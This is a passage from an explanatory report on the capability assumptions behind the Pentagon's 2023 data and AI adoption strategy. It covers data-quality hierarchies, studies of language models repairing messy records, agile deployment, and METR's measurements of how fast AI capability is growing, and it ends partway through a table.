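# What the Pentagon's 2023 Data, Analytics and AI Adoption Strategy Assumed About AI Capability

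## What is the Pentagon's 2023 AI adoption strategy, and where did it come from?

The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) is a 26-page plan for getting the United States military to use data, statistical analysis and artificial intelligence (AI) more widely and more quickly. Its subtitle is *Accelerating Decision Advantage*, where decision advantage means making better decisions faster than an adversary. The plan covers every "component" of the department, which is often called the Pentagon after its headquarters. Components are the military services, commands, agencies and other major parts of the department. The strategy replaced a 2018 AI strategy and a 2020 data strategy.

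The plan describes an organisation that could keep deploying new tools as they came, and doesn't list specific weapons or software. Craig Martell, who led the office that wrote it, explained why on the day of its release, in the Department of Defense's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023). Technologies change, he said, and what wins today might not win tomorrow, so the office chose not to pick "a handful of AI-enabled warfighting capabilities". The plan also doesn't forecast what AI systems will be able to do by any given year, so readers have to infer what the Pentagon expected of AI in 2023 from what it planned to do.

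### The office that wrote it

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office wrote the strategy. Both the office and its head are known as the CDAO. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense and the department's second-ranking official, set up the office in two memos, which appear together in the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022). The memo of 8 December 2021 created the post. The memo of 1 February 2022 opened the office and assigned it to write strategy and policy for data, analytics and AI, remove obstacles to their use, build shared digital infrastructure, and spread proven tools. The CDAO reported directly to Hicks.

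The new office absorbed four older bodies:

- the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which ran AI pilot projects and tried to spread the ones that worked;
- the office of the Chief Data Officer, which managed and coordinated data;
- the Defense Digital Service, which, according to CFR's *Why DoD's New Approach to Data and Artificial Intelligence Should Enhance National Defense*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, found digital solutions to internal data and security problems;
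- Advana, an analytics programme that came from the comptroller, the department's finance chief.

Advana was added later, as the December memo covered only the other three. Nextgov's *DOD to Hire First-Ever Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2021) reported the department's reasoning at the time that the change would bring "greater integration and unity of mission" and was not meant to add a layer of management.

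Integration took a while. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* (2024) found that in June 2024 more than 60 directives, legal issuances and other official documents still listed one of the four old bodies as their owner. Officials at the CDAO and the office of the Chief Information Officer also disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and therefore about who was responsible for it. Hicks had ordered a charter for the CDAO by June 2022, but the office did not issue one until November 2024.

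In August 2025 the department placed the CDAO under the official in charge of research and engineering. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that by November 2026 a rebrand ordered by President Trump had turned it into the Super Intelligence Office (SIO).

### The two strategies it replaced

The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy is sometimes dated 2019. According to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019), Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary, approved a classified version in June 2018, and the department released an unclassified summary in February 2019. The summary defined AI as "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", and its examples included recognising patterns and making predictions.

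The 2018 plan relied heavily on one organisation, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The centre was to choose pressing problems, build prototypes with outside partners and spread the ones that worked, using shared data, software tools and cloud computing. Its first two projects were predicting when equipment would need maintenance and helping with disaster relief, for instance by finding the fire line of a wildfire in video and still images. Any AI project costing more than $15 million had to go through the centre first. The plan also covered ethics and safety at length, areas in which the department wanted to lead other countries.

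The 2020 *DoD Data Strategy* responded to a more basic complaint, that commanders and other decision-makers could not get trustworthy data in time to use it. In the foreword, David Norquist, who had succeeded Shanahan as deputy secretary, told leaders to "treat data as a weapon system". The strategy's seven goals, known by the acronym VAULTIS, were to make data visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure. The CDAO kept these goals in an appendix to the 2023 strategy.

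The CDAO's drafters said that, since the 2018 plan, industry had come to sell far more tools for "federated" environments, in which separate organisations run their own systems but can still exchange data. Components could buy many of these products and keep their own engineers for military problems that no vendor was solving. The 2023 plan therefore leaves much more to the components than the 2018 plan did, except that the drafters wanted to centralise some AI development platforms.

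Pressure from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, also shaped the new strategy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reviewed nine of the department's AI strategies and plans and reported that they did not fully describe the funding and other resources AI would need, or the risks of adopting it. GAO asked the department to make future strategies fuller and to review regularly whether its AI strategy needed changing. It later counted both requests as met because of the 2023 strategy and the guidance that followed.

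### Two dates

The strategy's cover is dated 27 June 2023, the day the department's Office of Prepublication and Security Review cleared it for public release. Hicks released it on 2 November 2023. Officials had aimed to release it by the end of the summer, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon redefines its overarching plan to accelerate data and AI adoption* (2023). CDAO staff told the Inspector General that publication took longer than they had expected. The strategy went through the department's formal coordination process before it was signed, but the CDAO later argued that its follow-up guidance did not need to.

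The gap between the late June text and the November launch matters because a lot happened in AI in 2023. The text is evidence of what the department was willing to put in writing by June, which can differ from what Hicks and Martell thought when they spoke at the launch. Hicks told reporters that the strategy had updates to account for recent advances in generative AI, a claim that can be checked against the June text.

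### Outcomes, goals and duties

The Department of Defense broke decision advantage down into five outcomes:

- awareness and understanding of the battlespace;
- planning and use of forces that can adapt;
- fast, precise and resilient "kill chains", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it;
- resilient supply and maintenance;
- efficient business operations.

The strategy links the last of these to combat, arguing that an advantage there depends on hundreds or thousands of decisions made by staff far from the front.

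Six goals serve these outcomes:

- Improve data management. Good data forms the base of the plan's pyramid, the "AI Hierarchy of Needs".
- Deliver useful tools for business and warfighting, starting small. A user who asks for an advanced decision-support model might get a simple dashboard first.
- Strengthen governance and remove policy barriers.
- Invest in federated infrastructure whose parts work together.
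- Build up the "ecosystem" of partners in industry, universities, other agencies and allied countries.
- Hire, train and keep people with digital skills.

The goal on partners includes a rule for acquiring software called "adopt-buy-create". Leaders should first adopt software that another part of the department already sponsors. If none is suitable, they should buy a commercial product. They should create their own only for specifically military needs that neither option can meet.

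The strategy's implementation duties were light. Each component had until 1 January 2024, 60 days after publication, to name a team or office responsible for carrying out the strategy, but did not have to reorganise itself to match the CDAO's structure. The CDAO would review the strategy every year and report to the CDAO Council, a body of senior officials from across the department. It would also publish more detailed guidance, with performance measures to be agreed with the components.

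The records disagree about when the guidance for implementing the strategy was issued. GAO dates it to March 2024. The CDAO's letter to the Inspector General says it was emailed on 12 March 2023, but that is almost certainly a slip for 2024, since the strategy itself came out almost eight months after the earlier date. The Inspector General found the implementation plan still in draft in June 2024 and warned that the CDAO might not be able to oversee the work without an approved one. The CDAO rejected that warning, saying that a working group was already following the guidance. People from 44 organisations had attended the group's meetings that spring. By November 2024 the Inspector General had received a final version and closed the matter. According to GAO, at least one further piece, an appendix meant to help officials make decisions, was still in internal review in May 2025.

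The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, issued a newer AI strategy memorandum on 9 January, but the 2023 strategy is still in some use. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* cites both documents as its authority.

### Some terms

The 2023 strategy does not define AI, although the 2018 summary did. When the Inspector General asked for key terms to be defined, the CDAO replied that the definitions belonged in a separate policy instruction it was still preparing. Comparing the strategy with what AI companies were saying at the time requires a few definitions.

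A *large language model* is a system that can write, answer questions and produce computer code after being trained on very large amounts of text. The best-known example is the system behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. *Generative AI* is a broader term for AI that produces text, images or code. A *frontier lab* is a company that builds the most capable general models. In 2023, the frontier labs were mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

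*General capability* is the degree to which one AI system can do a wide range of intellectual tasks without being built separately for each. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though speakers draw the line in different places and their own definitions sometimes matter. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people.

### How to find an assumption in a plan

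A *capability assumption* is something a plan takes for granted about what AI will be able to do and by when. Planners sometimes state these assumptions outright. More often, they make choices that would make sense only if AI developed a certain way, and a reader can infer the assumption from those choices.

The plan's details can suggest what its planners expected of AI. A ten-year commitment makes sense if the technology will still be recognisable in ten years. Planners who order a separate system for every task presumably don't expect one system to handle them all. What they treat as scarce is also informative, because a shortage of specialists is a smaller worry if AI will soon do the specialists' work. So is whether they leave decisions to people or machines. Finally, if a jump in what AI can do is not among the events that would make them reconsider the plan, they probably weren't expecting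 one.

A hypothetical port authority publishes a ten-year plan for translating shipping documents, with no forecast about machine translation. The authority hires forty translators on ten-year contracts and buys separate dictionary software for each language. It names a shortage of Korean speakers as its main risk, requires a translator to sign every page, and will revise the plan only if shipping volumes change. Even without a forecast, the plan assumes that machines will keep helping translators and won't replace them within ten years.

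The method has limits. The law may require the signature on every page, in which case the signature isn't evidence of how good the authority thinks machines are. A planning horizon may simply follow the budget cycle. Several signs pointing the same way are much stronger evidence than one, and an omission is the weakest sign, since planners leave things out for many reasons.

Both older Pentagon strategies contain fairly explicit assumptions of this kind. The 2018 strategy calls for AI to take over tedious and repetitive tasks so that people can turn to "higher-level reasoning and judgment", where it says the human role remains critical. That was a fair description of AI in 2018, but the strategy doesn't say when it might stop being true or indicate that anyone would check. The 2020 strategy predicts that labelled training data, and the models built from it, will increasingly become the department's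 most valuable digital assets. This makes most sense if the military's AI comes largely from models trained on its own examples.

The 2023 strategy needs a more careful reading because it deliberately commits to less. It has no end date. The nearest thing to a deadline came from outside the text, where experts had been warning that the armed forces must be "AI-ready" by 2025, and Hicks called the strategy "a key piece of how we get there". The strategy calls for centralising AI platforms because too few people had the expertise to customise AI systems and make them safe and reliable, a shortage it describes as "a limiting factor". This assumes that useful military AI would continue to need experts to adapt it and that those experts would remain scarce.

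## Why does the strategy put data quality beneath AI, and does that ordering hold for general models?

The strategy's "AI Hierarchy of Needs" is a pyramid with data at the base and AI at the top, in which each layer depends on the one below. This ordering assumes that an organisation with poor data won't get much out of AI, however good AI becomes. That was the conventional view among data scientists in 2023, based on experience with models that organisations trained on their own records. But the large language models arriving that year had learned most of what they could do from data from outside the organisations using them.

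### The layers of the pyramid

The Department of Defense put quality data at the base on the grounds that all analytics and AI need trusted, high-quality data.

The middle layer is "insightful analytics and metrics", which in practice meant dashboards, charts and statistics about how the department was doing. In a *Statement for the Record* for a House subcommittee, Martell (2023) said that most of the department's analytic applications had relied on data collected monthly or even quarterly, and that senior officials had worked from PowerPoint slides instead of live figures.

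The strategy's definition of this layer includes "foundational models", by which the drafters almost certainly meant ordinary statistical models. The phrase can mislead a reader today because, in machine learning, a foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, such as the one behind ChatGPT. The drafters put "foundational models" next to "visualizations", one layer below AI, and said these models would help leaders understand the key variables in their field. Martell's statement describes the same layer as analysts building models "to explore variables", which is ordinary statistical work. The phrase is therefore no evidence that the drafters were planning around general models.

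The top layer of the pyramid is "Responsible AI", the department's term for designing, building and using AI in line with its ethical principles. The pyramid doesn't separate weaker AI from stronger AI, so a program that spots trucks in photographs would belong in the same layer as a system that could do most of an analyst's job.

Two sets of processes support the pyramid's layers. Data governance, the rules on who owns data and what standards it must meet, supports data quality and analytics. Assurance, meaning testing and checking, supports Responsible AI. "Enablers" such as the management of digital talent surround the pyramid. The department's press release listed the layers and processes together, and Nextgov's *DOD's new AI and data strategy aims to scale adoption* described governance and assurance as separate tiers.

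The pyramid was also meant to help officials judge how ready their organisations were for AI. The CDAO later expanded it into *Pathway to AI Readiness*, a guide with questions for each part.

### Earlier versions and a likely origin

Martell was already using the phrase "hierarchy of needs" in September 2022, three months after he started the job. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon artificial intelligence official says real data to guide work* (2022) reported that he called data the basis of his office's hierarchy.

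In his opening remarks to Congress on 9 March 2023, printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Defense in a Digital Era* (2024), he instead put "talent, culture, and leadership" in the bottom layer, followed by quality data, then analytics and AI. His written statement for the same hearing listed those enablers last and called quality data the foundation. His deputy, Margie Palmieri, gave Bloomberg Government the version with the enablers first.

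By the June text, people had moved from the base of the diagram to the area around it. The top layer had also changed, from "AI/ML services" in Martell's written statement to "Responsible AI". These were probably changes in presentation more than changes of mind, since Martell called data his top priority in both his spoken and written testimony. In every version, results depended on the department's people, data and processes, and the diagram did not include progress in AI itself.

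The idea was well known outside government. In 2017, the data scientist Monica Rogati published a "hierarchy of needs" modeled on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's ranking of human needs. In *Dr. Julia Silge* (2021), an interview by the data science software company RStudio, Silge, also a data scientist, described Rogati's hierarchy as having data collection at the bottom, analytics in the middle and machine learning at the top.

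Neither the strategy nor Martell's statement credits Rogati. But the name and order match hers, and Martell had led machine learning teams at LinkedIn, Dropbox and Lyft, so the idea very likely came to the Pentagon from industry. Rogati advised companies to build one narrow slice of the pyramid from bottom to top before widening it. She also thought tools might someday handle dirty data on their own, a possibility the Pentagon's version leaves out.

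### What counts as good data

An appendix to the strategy gives components two checklists. One has seven "dimensions" of data quality, which concern the condition of the data. The other, the VAULTIS list from the 2020 data strategy, mostly covers whether people can find, combine and safely use the data.

If a mechanic replaces a hydraulic pump on a military helicopter and logs the job, the record could fall short on each of the seven dimensions.

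| Dimension | What it requires | How the pump record could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The record matches what happened | The mechanic types the wrong serial number |
| Completeness | The expected information is there | The reason for the replacement is blank |
| Conformity | The record follows agreed formats | The date has the day and month in the wrong order |
| Consistency | A value looks the same wherever it appears | One system has "hyd pump" and another "pump, hydraulic" |
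| Uniqueness | One event has one record | Two shifts log the job, so the pump seems to have failed twice |
| Integrity | People know where the data came from and what happened to it | Someone changes the flight hours later and leaves no trace |
| Timeliness | Data reaches users soon enough | Planners see the entry a month after the repair |

VAULTIS raises different questions about the same log.

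| Attribute | Question about the maintenance log |
|---|---|
| Visible | Can a planner at headquarters discover that the log exists? |
| Accessible | Can the planner retrieve it when needed? |
| Understandable | Do the notes explain what each repair code means? |
| Linked | Does the pump's serial number lead to its purchase record and the helicopter's flight hours? |
| Trustworthy | Can a commander rely on the log when choosing which helicopters fly? |
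| Interoperable | Can another service's system take in the log without losing its meaning? |
| Secure | Can the department keep out an intruder who wants to count the helicopters under repair? |

The department regarded the two lists as complementary. Records aren't much use unless they are correct and people can get at them. To improve both quality and access, the department planned to treat data "as a product", with a team responsible for maintaining each data set for the people who use it.

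The appendix ties data quality to what users need and leaves each component to work out its own measures. It sets no minimum standard, so a commander couldn't tell from the strategy how good the data had to be before AI became worth having.

### "A fool's errand"

According to MeriTalk (2023), Martell said at the November 2023 launch, "If you do not have high-quality data, AI is a fool's errand." He said the same of analytics.

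Martell also said that the order of the pyramid was logical, not temporal. He had told Congress in March that his office would work on every layer at once and wouldn't hold back AI until the data was perfect. A team can start on a model while colleagues are still cleaning the records, but in his view, the model will be bad if the records stay bad.

Martell put data first partly because he thought algorithms were no longer scarce. In March, Matt Gaetz, a Republican congressman, asked him whether the United States had to catch up with China in AI. Martell replied that anybody could now get most algorithms and that AI's robustness came from having the right data. China, he said, was "doubling down on high-quality data" and computing power.

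Another reason was the value he placed on labelled data, meaning examples with the right answer attached. He told the subcommittee that the military's own experts should identify objects on a battlefield and label the data, a job the department was leaving to industry. In *Clean Data First, Develop AI Later*, published by the military communications association AFCEA as he left office in 2024, he called labelled data the military's real intellectual property. He said 90% of the work in the field was labelling data or putting it in the right format, and only 10% was producing the model.

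He also thought that most people who asked for AI didn't need it. In Defense News' *Pentagon's AI ambitions require high-quality data, CDAO's Martell says* (2022), he said they wanted a good dashboard "that just tells them where their stuff is". By 2024 he estimated that good data and a dashboard could satisfy 80% of the demand for AI.

If Martell was right about demand, data and dashboards should come first under almost any forecast of AI, so the pyramid is weaker evidence of the department's expectations than it first appears. But people ask for what they think is possible, and Martell had formed his view of demand by mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release.

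### Models trained on the owner's records

Martell's claim fits one kind of AI very well, a model that an organisation trains for a single task on its own labelled data.

Suppose analysts want to predict when helicopter pumps will fail. They collect thousands of past records, each with the pump's age, temperature and vibration, and label each record by whether the pump failed within the next 50 flight hours. During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The model starts with no information about pumps, so it learns about them only from these records.

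Suppose the mechanics often replaced healthy pumps as a precaution and logged these jobs as failures. The model will learn to predict when mechanics get cautious. The analysts will probably test it on records they held back from the same log. Those records contain the same mistake, so the model can score well even if it predicts pump failures badly, and the analysts may not notice.

Real maintenance logs have problems like this. *Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance* (Dimidov, Hawlader and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies of them. In those studies, truck repair logs had missing entries and typing errors. Logs for hospital sterilisers had uncertain dates, and some of the work recorded as repairs was preventive. Technicians at other firms often left out the codes for the part, the cause and the action taken.

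The department's picture of AI in 2023 was close to this example. Martell's statement named predictive maintenance, vehicle detection, fraud monitoring and automated searches of policy documents as valuable uses. Streilein's slides for a CDAO procurement day showed the hierarchy alongside a pipeline from mission data to training data to tested models. The claim "no good data, no good AI" is close to literally true for an organisation that makes its models this way.

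### Models that arrive already trained

A large language model is different because it can already write, summarise and program before the department gives it any data. The department's data becomes material for the model to work on rather than the main source of its ability, and how much data quality matters depends on the task. A messy maintenance log has no effect on debugging software, one of the uses for generative AI that Hicks mentioned at the launch, but it has a large effect on answering a question such as which helicopters can fly tomorrow.

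An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the ordering. Let D be the quality of an organisation's data, A the ability of its model and V the value it gets from AI, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the data is poor (D = 0.3) and the model is very good (A = 0.9).

If AI depends strictly on data, the lower number sets the limit:

V = min(D, A) = min(0.3, 0.9) = 0.3

Now suppose the dependence is only partial. The model delivers 60% of its potential value even with worthless data, and the other 40% depends on data quality:

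V = A(0.6 + 0.4D) = 0.9 × 0.72 ≈ 0.65

The table adds some variations.

| Situation | D | A | V, strict dependence | V, partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor data, very good model | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Poor data, mediocre model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Staff clean up the data | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| The model repairs half the shortfall in the data | 0.65 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
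| The model adds new errors to the data | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

If the dependence is strict, replacing the mediocre model with the very good one adds no value while the data stays poor. A planner can therefore ignore progress in AI until the data improves, and a strategy without an AI forecast makes sense. If the dependence is partial, the same replacement raises the value from 0.36 to 0.65, so a planner who ignores AI progress misses a large gain.

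The last two rows cover cases where AI itself changes the data, which the pyramid doesn't allow for. If the model can repair records, AI belongs partly beneath the data layer, and waiting for people to clean the data first could waste time. Martell's warning becomes more urgent if the model makes the records worse.

Nobody has measured the 60%. It might be close to zero for predicting pump failures from the log and close to 100% for debugging software.

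### Can models repair the data?

Evidence that a general model could help with messy records existed before the Pentagon wrote its strategy. Dimidov and colleagues cite 2022 work in which Narayan and colleagues used written prompts, without special training, to have OpenAI's GPT-3 find errors, fill in missing values and link records that refer to the same thing. GPT-3's results were competitive with those of existing systems, with very little human supervision.

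Dimidov and colleagues' own study is useful here because it deals with vehicle maintenance. Companies rarely release such logs, so the researchers generated artificial ones for a fleet of vehicles and then damaged them in six ways:

- the wrong kind of vehicle identifier, such as a device name in place of a licence plate;
- vehicles from outside the fleet;
- typos and labels from outside the approved list;
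- missing values;
- entries that only recorded a test of the computer system;
- wrong end dates for repairs.

They based these errors on real logs that a Colombian industrial group kept between 2021 and 2024. They then asked agents built on language models to clean the logs. For reference, the agents had a fleet register, odometer readings and a catalogue of 142 standard repairs, all free of errors.

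Some of the errors take careful cross-checking to find. In one example, the recorded end date of a repair is 21 June. Odometer readings show that the vehicle didn't move from 16 to 20 June but drove 108 kilometres on the 21st, so it had probably left the workshop earlier than recorded.

The agents handled generic cleaning well but had difficulty with errors that required knowledge of the field. The test was also easier than work in a real depot, because every vehicle was the same model and had at most one repair, and the reference data was perfect, which is seldom true in practice. However, the AI models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are considerably more capable.

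Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, suspected that language models do well on public tests of data repair partly because they already know the hospitals and films in the tables. They made versions of three public data sets, covering hospitals, films and craft beers, with invented names but the same errors in the same places. They also collected fresh records of real hospitals, films and beers. In all, they gave eight language models 21 tables, usually in batches of 20 rows.

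In the film table, some entries had a range of years instead of a single year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, repaired 91% of these when the films were real, but 18% when the researchers replaced the names with made-up ones built from English words and left the ranges unchanged. Picking the middle year would have been correct in 167 of the 190 cases, or 88%. The model had apparently relied on facts about famous films rather than the pattern in the table.

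The hospital data gave a similar result. On columns such as names and addresses, the scores of three commercial models fell by between 0.59 and 0.72, on a scale from 0 to 1, when invented syllables replaced the real names. Part of that loss was unavoidable because the new names also removed some real clues, such as the match between a hospital's state and its postcode. Yang and colleagues also looked for evidence that the models had memorised rows of the public tables and found none.

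A model can also damage correct data by replacing it with more familiar facts. In another test, the researchers gave well-known films different directors and treated those as the correct values for the table. With a standard prompt, commercial models changed between 68% and 100% of them back to the real directors. When explicitly told to go by the evidence in the table, they still changed up to 40%. In a military maintenance log, a model could make the same error by changing a correct entry for a helicopter's unusual pump to the standard part, and a mechanic may not find out until the wrong spare arrives.

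Models similarly seem to favour what is familiar when they query data. Yang and colleagues cite work by Bodensohn and colleagues, who found that models tended towards SQL, the usual language for querying databases, even when given explicit documentation for a different one.

Other cleaning methods are less sensitive to names. *TabClean* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a reusable program to clean the table instead of editing each value itself. Yang and colleagues found that this system kept its high scores on the hospital and beer tables after the names changed. It could use the whole table, including repeated records and regular formatting.

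Together, the studies suggest that general models depend partly on data quality. They can already clean up a good deal of bad data, which Martell didn't allow for in his "fool's errand" remark. They are weakest on data that is peculiar to its owner, as a lot of military data is. A model may do fairly well with Black Hawk helicopter records because there is plenty of public text about the aircraft. It will have learned much less about a secret programme whose part names have never appeared in public.

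### What still needs good local data

One argument for the data-first view is that a bad record may lack information that no model can recover. Yang and colleagues sort errors by how much evidence remains, and their scheme applies easily to the helicopter log. A date in the wrong format contains everything needed to fix it. A misspelt part name may have only one close match in the catalogue. But if nobody wrote down the pump's flight hours and no other system recorded them, the number is lost. A better model can make a more plausible guess, which is dangerous if someone enters the guess in the log as a fact.

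The same problem affects retrieval, the usual way of giving a general model access to an organisation's facts. Software searches the organisation's files for passages relevant to a question, and the model writes an answer from them. If the search turns up last year's version of a maintenance manual, the answer may be fluent but out of date. Retrieval matters more for classified facts, because a model trained on public text has no other way to get them. The department has to store these facts where authorised software can find them but unauthorised people can't. For this purpose, "accessible" and "secure" may matter more than tidy formatting, which a language model can often do without.

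Radha Plumb, who succeeded Martell in 2024, kept the data-first premise. At *AI Transformation at the DOD*, an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, she described AI as "a data hungry process" that needed usable data.

Testing also depends on good local data. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* points out that most AI tests use clean data and clear-cut tasks, while military decisions involve uncertainty and noise. It calls for a maintained collection of tests based on military work. Such tests need reliable answers to mark against, and those answers can easily be wrong. Yang and colleagues found that a spreadsheet had altered dates in a public table of medical articles, and that the altered dates had become the official "correct" answers. Of the 461 repairs credited to TabClean on that table, 434 reproduced the spreadsheet's changes.

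The labelled examples that Martell wanted the military to own could provide those answers. Thousands of battlefield images that experts have labelled correctly are a good test for any model the department might buy, even if nobody needs the images for training.

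## What does the agile adoption model assume about the pace of AI progress?

The Pentagon planned to cope with changes in AI mainly by releasing software early and revising it often. This "agile" method, common in commercial software firms, lets a team start work without knowing exactly what it will eventually need. It still assumes that the team can learn from each version before the technology changes. The 2023 strategy set a very fast target for the department's own releases but gave no estimate of how fast AI would change.

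### How the loop works

The Department of Defense described a continuous cycle linking developers and users. For a tool that warns a supply depot when a spare part is about to run out, it might go like this:

1. Developers build a "minimum viable product", the simplest version anyone can use. It might cover one depot and ten parts.
2. The depot's staff try it on real work.
3. Users, subject experts and professional testers report what went wrong. Perhaps the tool ignores parts that are already on a truck.
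4. Developers fix the fault and release a new version.
5. Once the tool passes rigorous testing, the department funds its upkeep and offers it to other depots, whose staff find new faults.

The Data, Analytics and AI Adoption Strategy predicts that each release will reduce risk a little. It compares the move to agile adoption to trading a heavy armoured force for one that can manoeuvre, and says the move will bring deployment speed "measured in hours or days, not months or years".

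That target is realistic for a fix to software that is already running. To make such fixes easier, the strategy aimed to automate "continuous authorization to operate", a security approval that lets a team keep changing a system without reapplying each time. Getting a new product into the department took much longer. Martell told the House Armed Services Committee in March 2023 that the acquisition system had surprised him, because officials set out requirements and the product arrived five years later, in a world that had "changed drastically".

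One of the CDAO's own loops also ran more slowly than the target. The office was building a "data integration layer", software that lets the services' separate systems exchange data, and testing it in exercises called the Global Information Dominance Experiments. In a written answer to the committee, Martell promised a first prototype by the end of May 2023, a trial in June and July, and then a new version every quarter.

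Martell knew that moving quickly could cause problems later. In Breaking Defense's *‘Fight tonight’ vs ‘Getting it right’*, he described a sergeant who writes a useful program at a hackathon and then moves to another post. "Who fixes it in the night when it's broken?" he asked. If the military cared only about fighting tonight, he said, it could hire a contractor to build an isolated system for each problem. The department had done that for decades, and the systems couldn't exchange information.

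### "Flawless forecasting"

The 2023 Data, Analytics and AI Adoption Strategy says the department would manage risks "not by flawless forecasting, but by continuous deployment powered by campaigns of learning". The preceding sentence is about the technical vulnerabilities that wider use of data and AI would bring, so the strategy is mostly referring to faults in software the department has fielded, rather than refusing to predict AI progress in general. Continuous deployment is a sensible way to handle such faults, since nobody can list them all in advance. It would work less well if the AI on the market suddenly improved, because the department might then have to scrap a product instead of patching it.

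The word "flawless" also makes the alternative look worse than it is. Even without a flawless forecast, which no one can make, a planner can describe three rough futures and check whether the plan would work in each.

The strategy addresses the pace of AI more directly in its discussion of risk management, where it says that the "nonlinear evolution" of these technologies, together with their wide adoption, presents "unique foresight challenges, especially for resource planning". It doesn't explain "nonlinear", which could mean that progress would accelerate, come in jumps or sometimes stall, but the word is still the clearest evidence in the text that the strategy did not assume smooth progress. Elsewhere it refers to "iterative technology advancements", which suggests smaller steps. Its remedy for the foresight problem is flexible funding and staying adaptive, so it seems to treat the problem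 largely as one of budgeting.

The strategy's predictions are about adoption. It predicts that the department will use AI more and more until it is "nearly ubiquitous", and that rivals will field more of it too. It also says that demand for computing power will "grow exponentially as adoption scales". Larger and more capable models would also raise demand, but the strategy doesn't give that as a reason. Its forecast could come true even if AI never improved, as long as enough people started using it.

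### Planning without a forecast

Researchers who study how to plan when forecasts are poor call uncertainty "deep" when decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how likely the possible futures are or how their actions will turn out.

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out one approach, robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They worked at RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US military. An analyst tests each plan against many possible futures, often thousands of them on a computer, finds the conditions in which it fails, and tries to repair it. The aim is a plan that does acceptably well in nearly all of these futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one. Analysts often measure a plan by its *regret*, the difference between its result in some future and the best result any plan could have had there.

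Suppose an intelligence office needs software to sort foreign documents. The table gives invented scores out of 10, with the regret in brackets.

| Plan | AI improves slowly | AI improves steadily | AI suddenly improves | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a custom system on a five-year contract | 9 (0) | 6 (1) | 2 (7) | 7 |
| Wait for better commercial models | 2 (7) | 5 (2) | 9 (0) | 7 |
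| Buy year by year and stay free to switch | 7 (2) | 7 (0) | 6 (3) | 3 |

Buying year by year has the smallest worst-case regret, though it is the best plan in only one of the three futures. But if the office were 90% sure of slow progress and gave the other two futures 5% each, the custom system would be the better choice by expected score, at 8.5 against about 7 for buying year by year.

The Pentagon's strategy resembles buying year by year. It tells officials to avoid dependence on a single vendor and to keep the rights to government data. Martell told Congress he wanted a "marketplace" in which two commanders could choose different vendors' apps for the same job. He also allowed for surprises from outside, saying, "Three guys in a garage might actually change the game." But robust decision making starts with a set of futures to test, and the strategy contains none, so a reader can't tell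 whether anyone had checked the plan against a sudden improvement in AI.

Other methods build the response to change into the plan. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013), by Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues, describes one that grew out of Dutch water management. Planners begin with an action that works now, estimate the conditions in which it would stop working, and prepare the next action in advance. They also choose *signposts* to monitor and *triggers*, the values at which they will switch to the next action.

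A coastal town might have a sea wall that is good for a rise of 50 centimetres and need 20 years to build a barrier to replace it. The trigger for starting work is

trigger = failure level − (rate of rise × building time)

If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, the town has to start when the rise reaches 50 − (1 × 20) = 30 centimetres. At 2 centimetres a year, it has to start at 10 centimetres. At 3 centimetres a year, the starting point is below zero, so the town is already late. The town needs a gauge and a rough idea of the rate, but it doesn't need to predict the year the wall will fail.

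*Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), written by James Dewar and colleagues at RAND for the US Army, describes a related method. Planners list the assumptions a plan depends on and choose signposts that would warn them when one was failing.

All these methods rely on noticing changes and adjusting to them. They work only if feedback comes faster than the world changes, people can undo their mistakes, warning signs are visible early enough, and whoever sees them has the authority and money to act.

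### How far behind is too far?

Suppose the ability of the best available AI doubles every T months, and the department takes L months to get a new model to its users. If C₀ is the ability of the best model at the start, its ability after t months is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/T)

The users have what was the best model L months earlier, so they are behind by a factor of

C(t) / C(t − L) = 2^(L/T)

One measure of ability that can be used for T is the *time horizon*, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts an AI agent will have a 50% chance of success. Most of the evidence comes from software tasks.

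Data that METR first released in March 2025, too late for the Pentagon's drafters, showed that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, crediting the figure to the news site The Information.

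| Fielding lag | T = 7 months | T = 4.3 months | T = 3.6 months |
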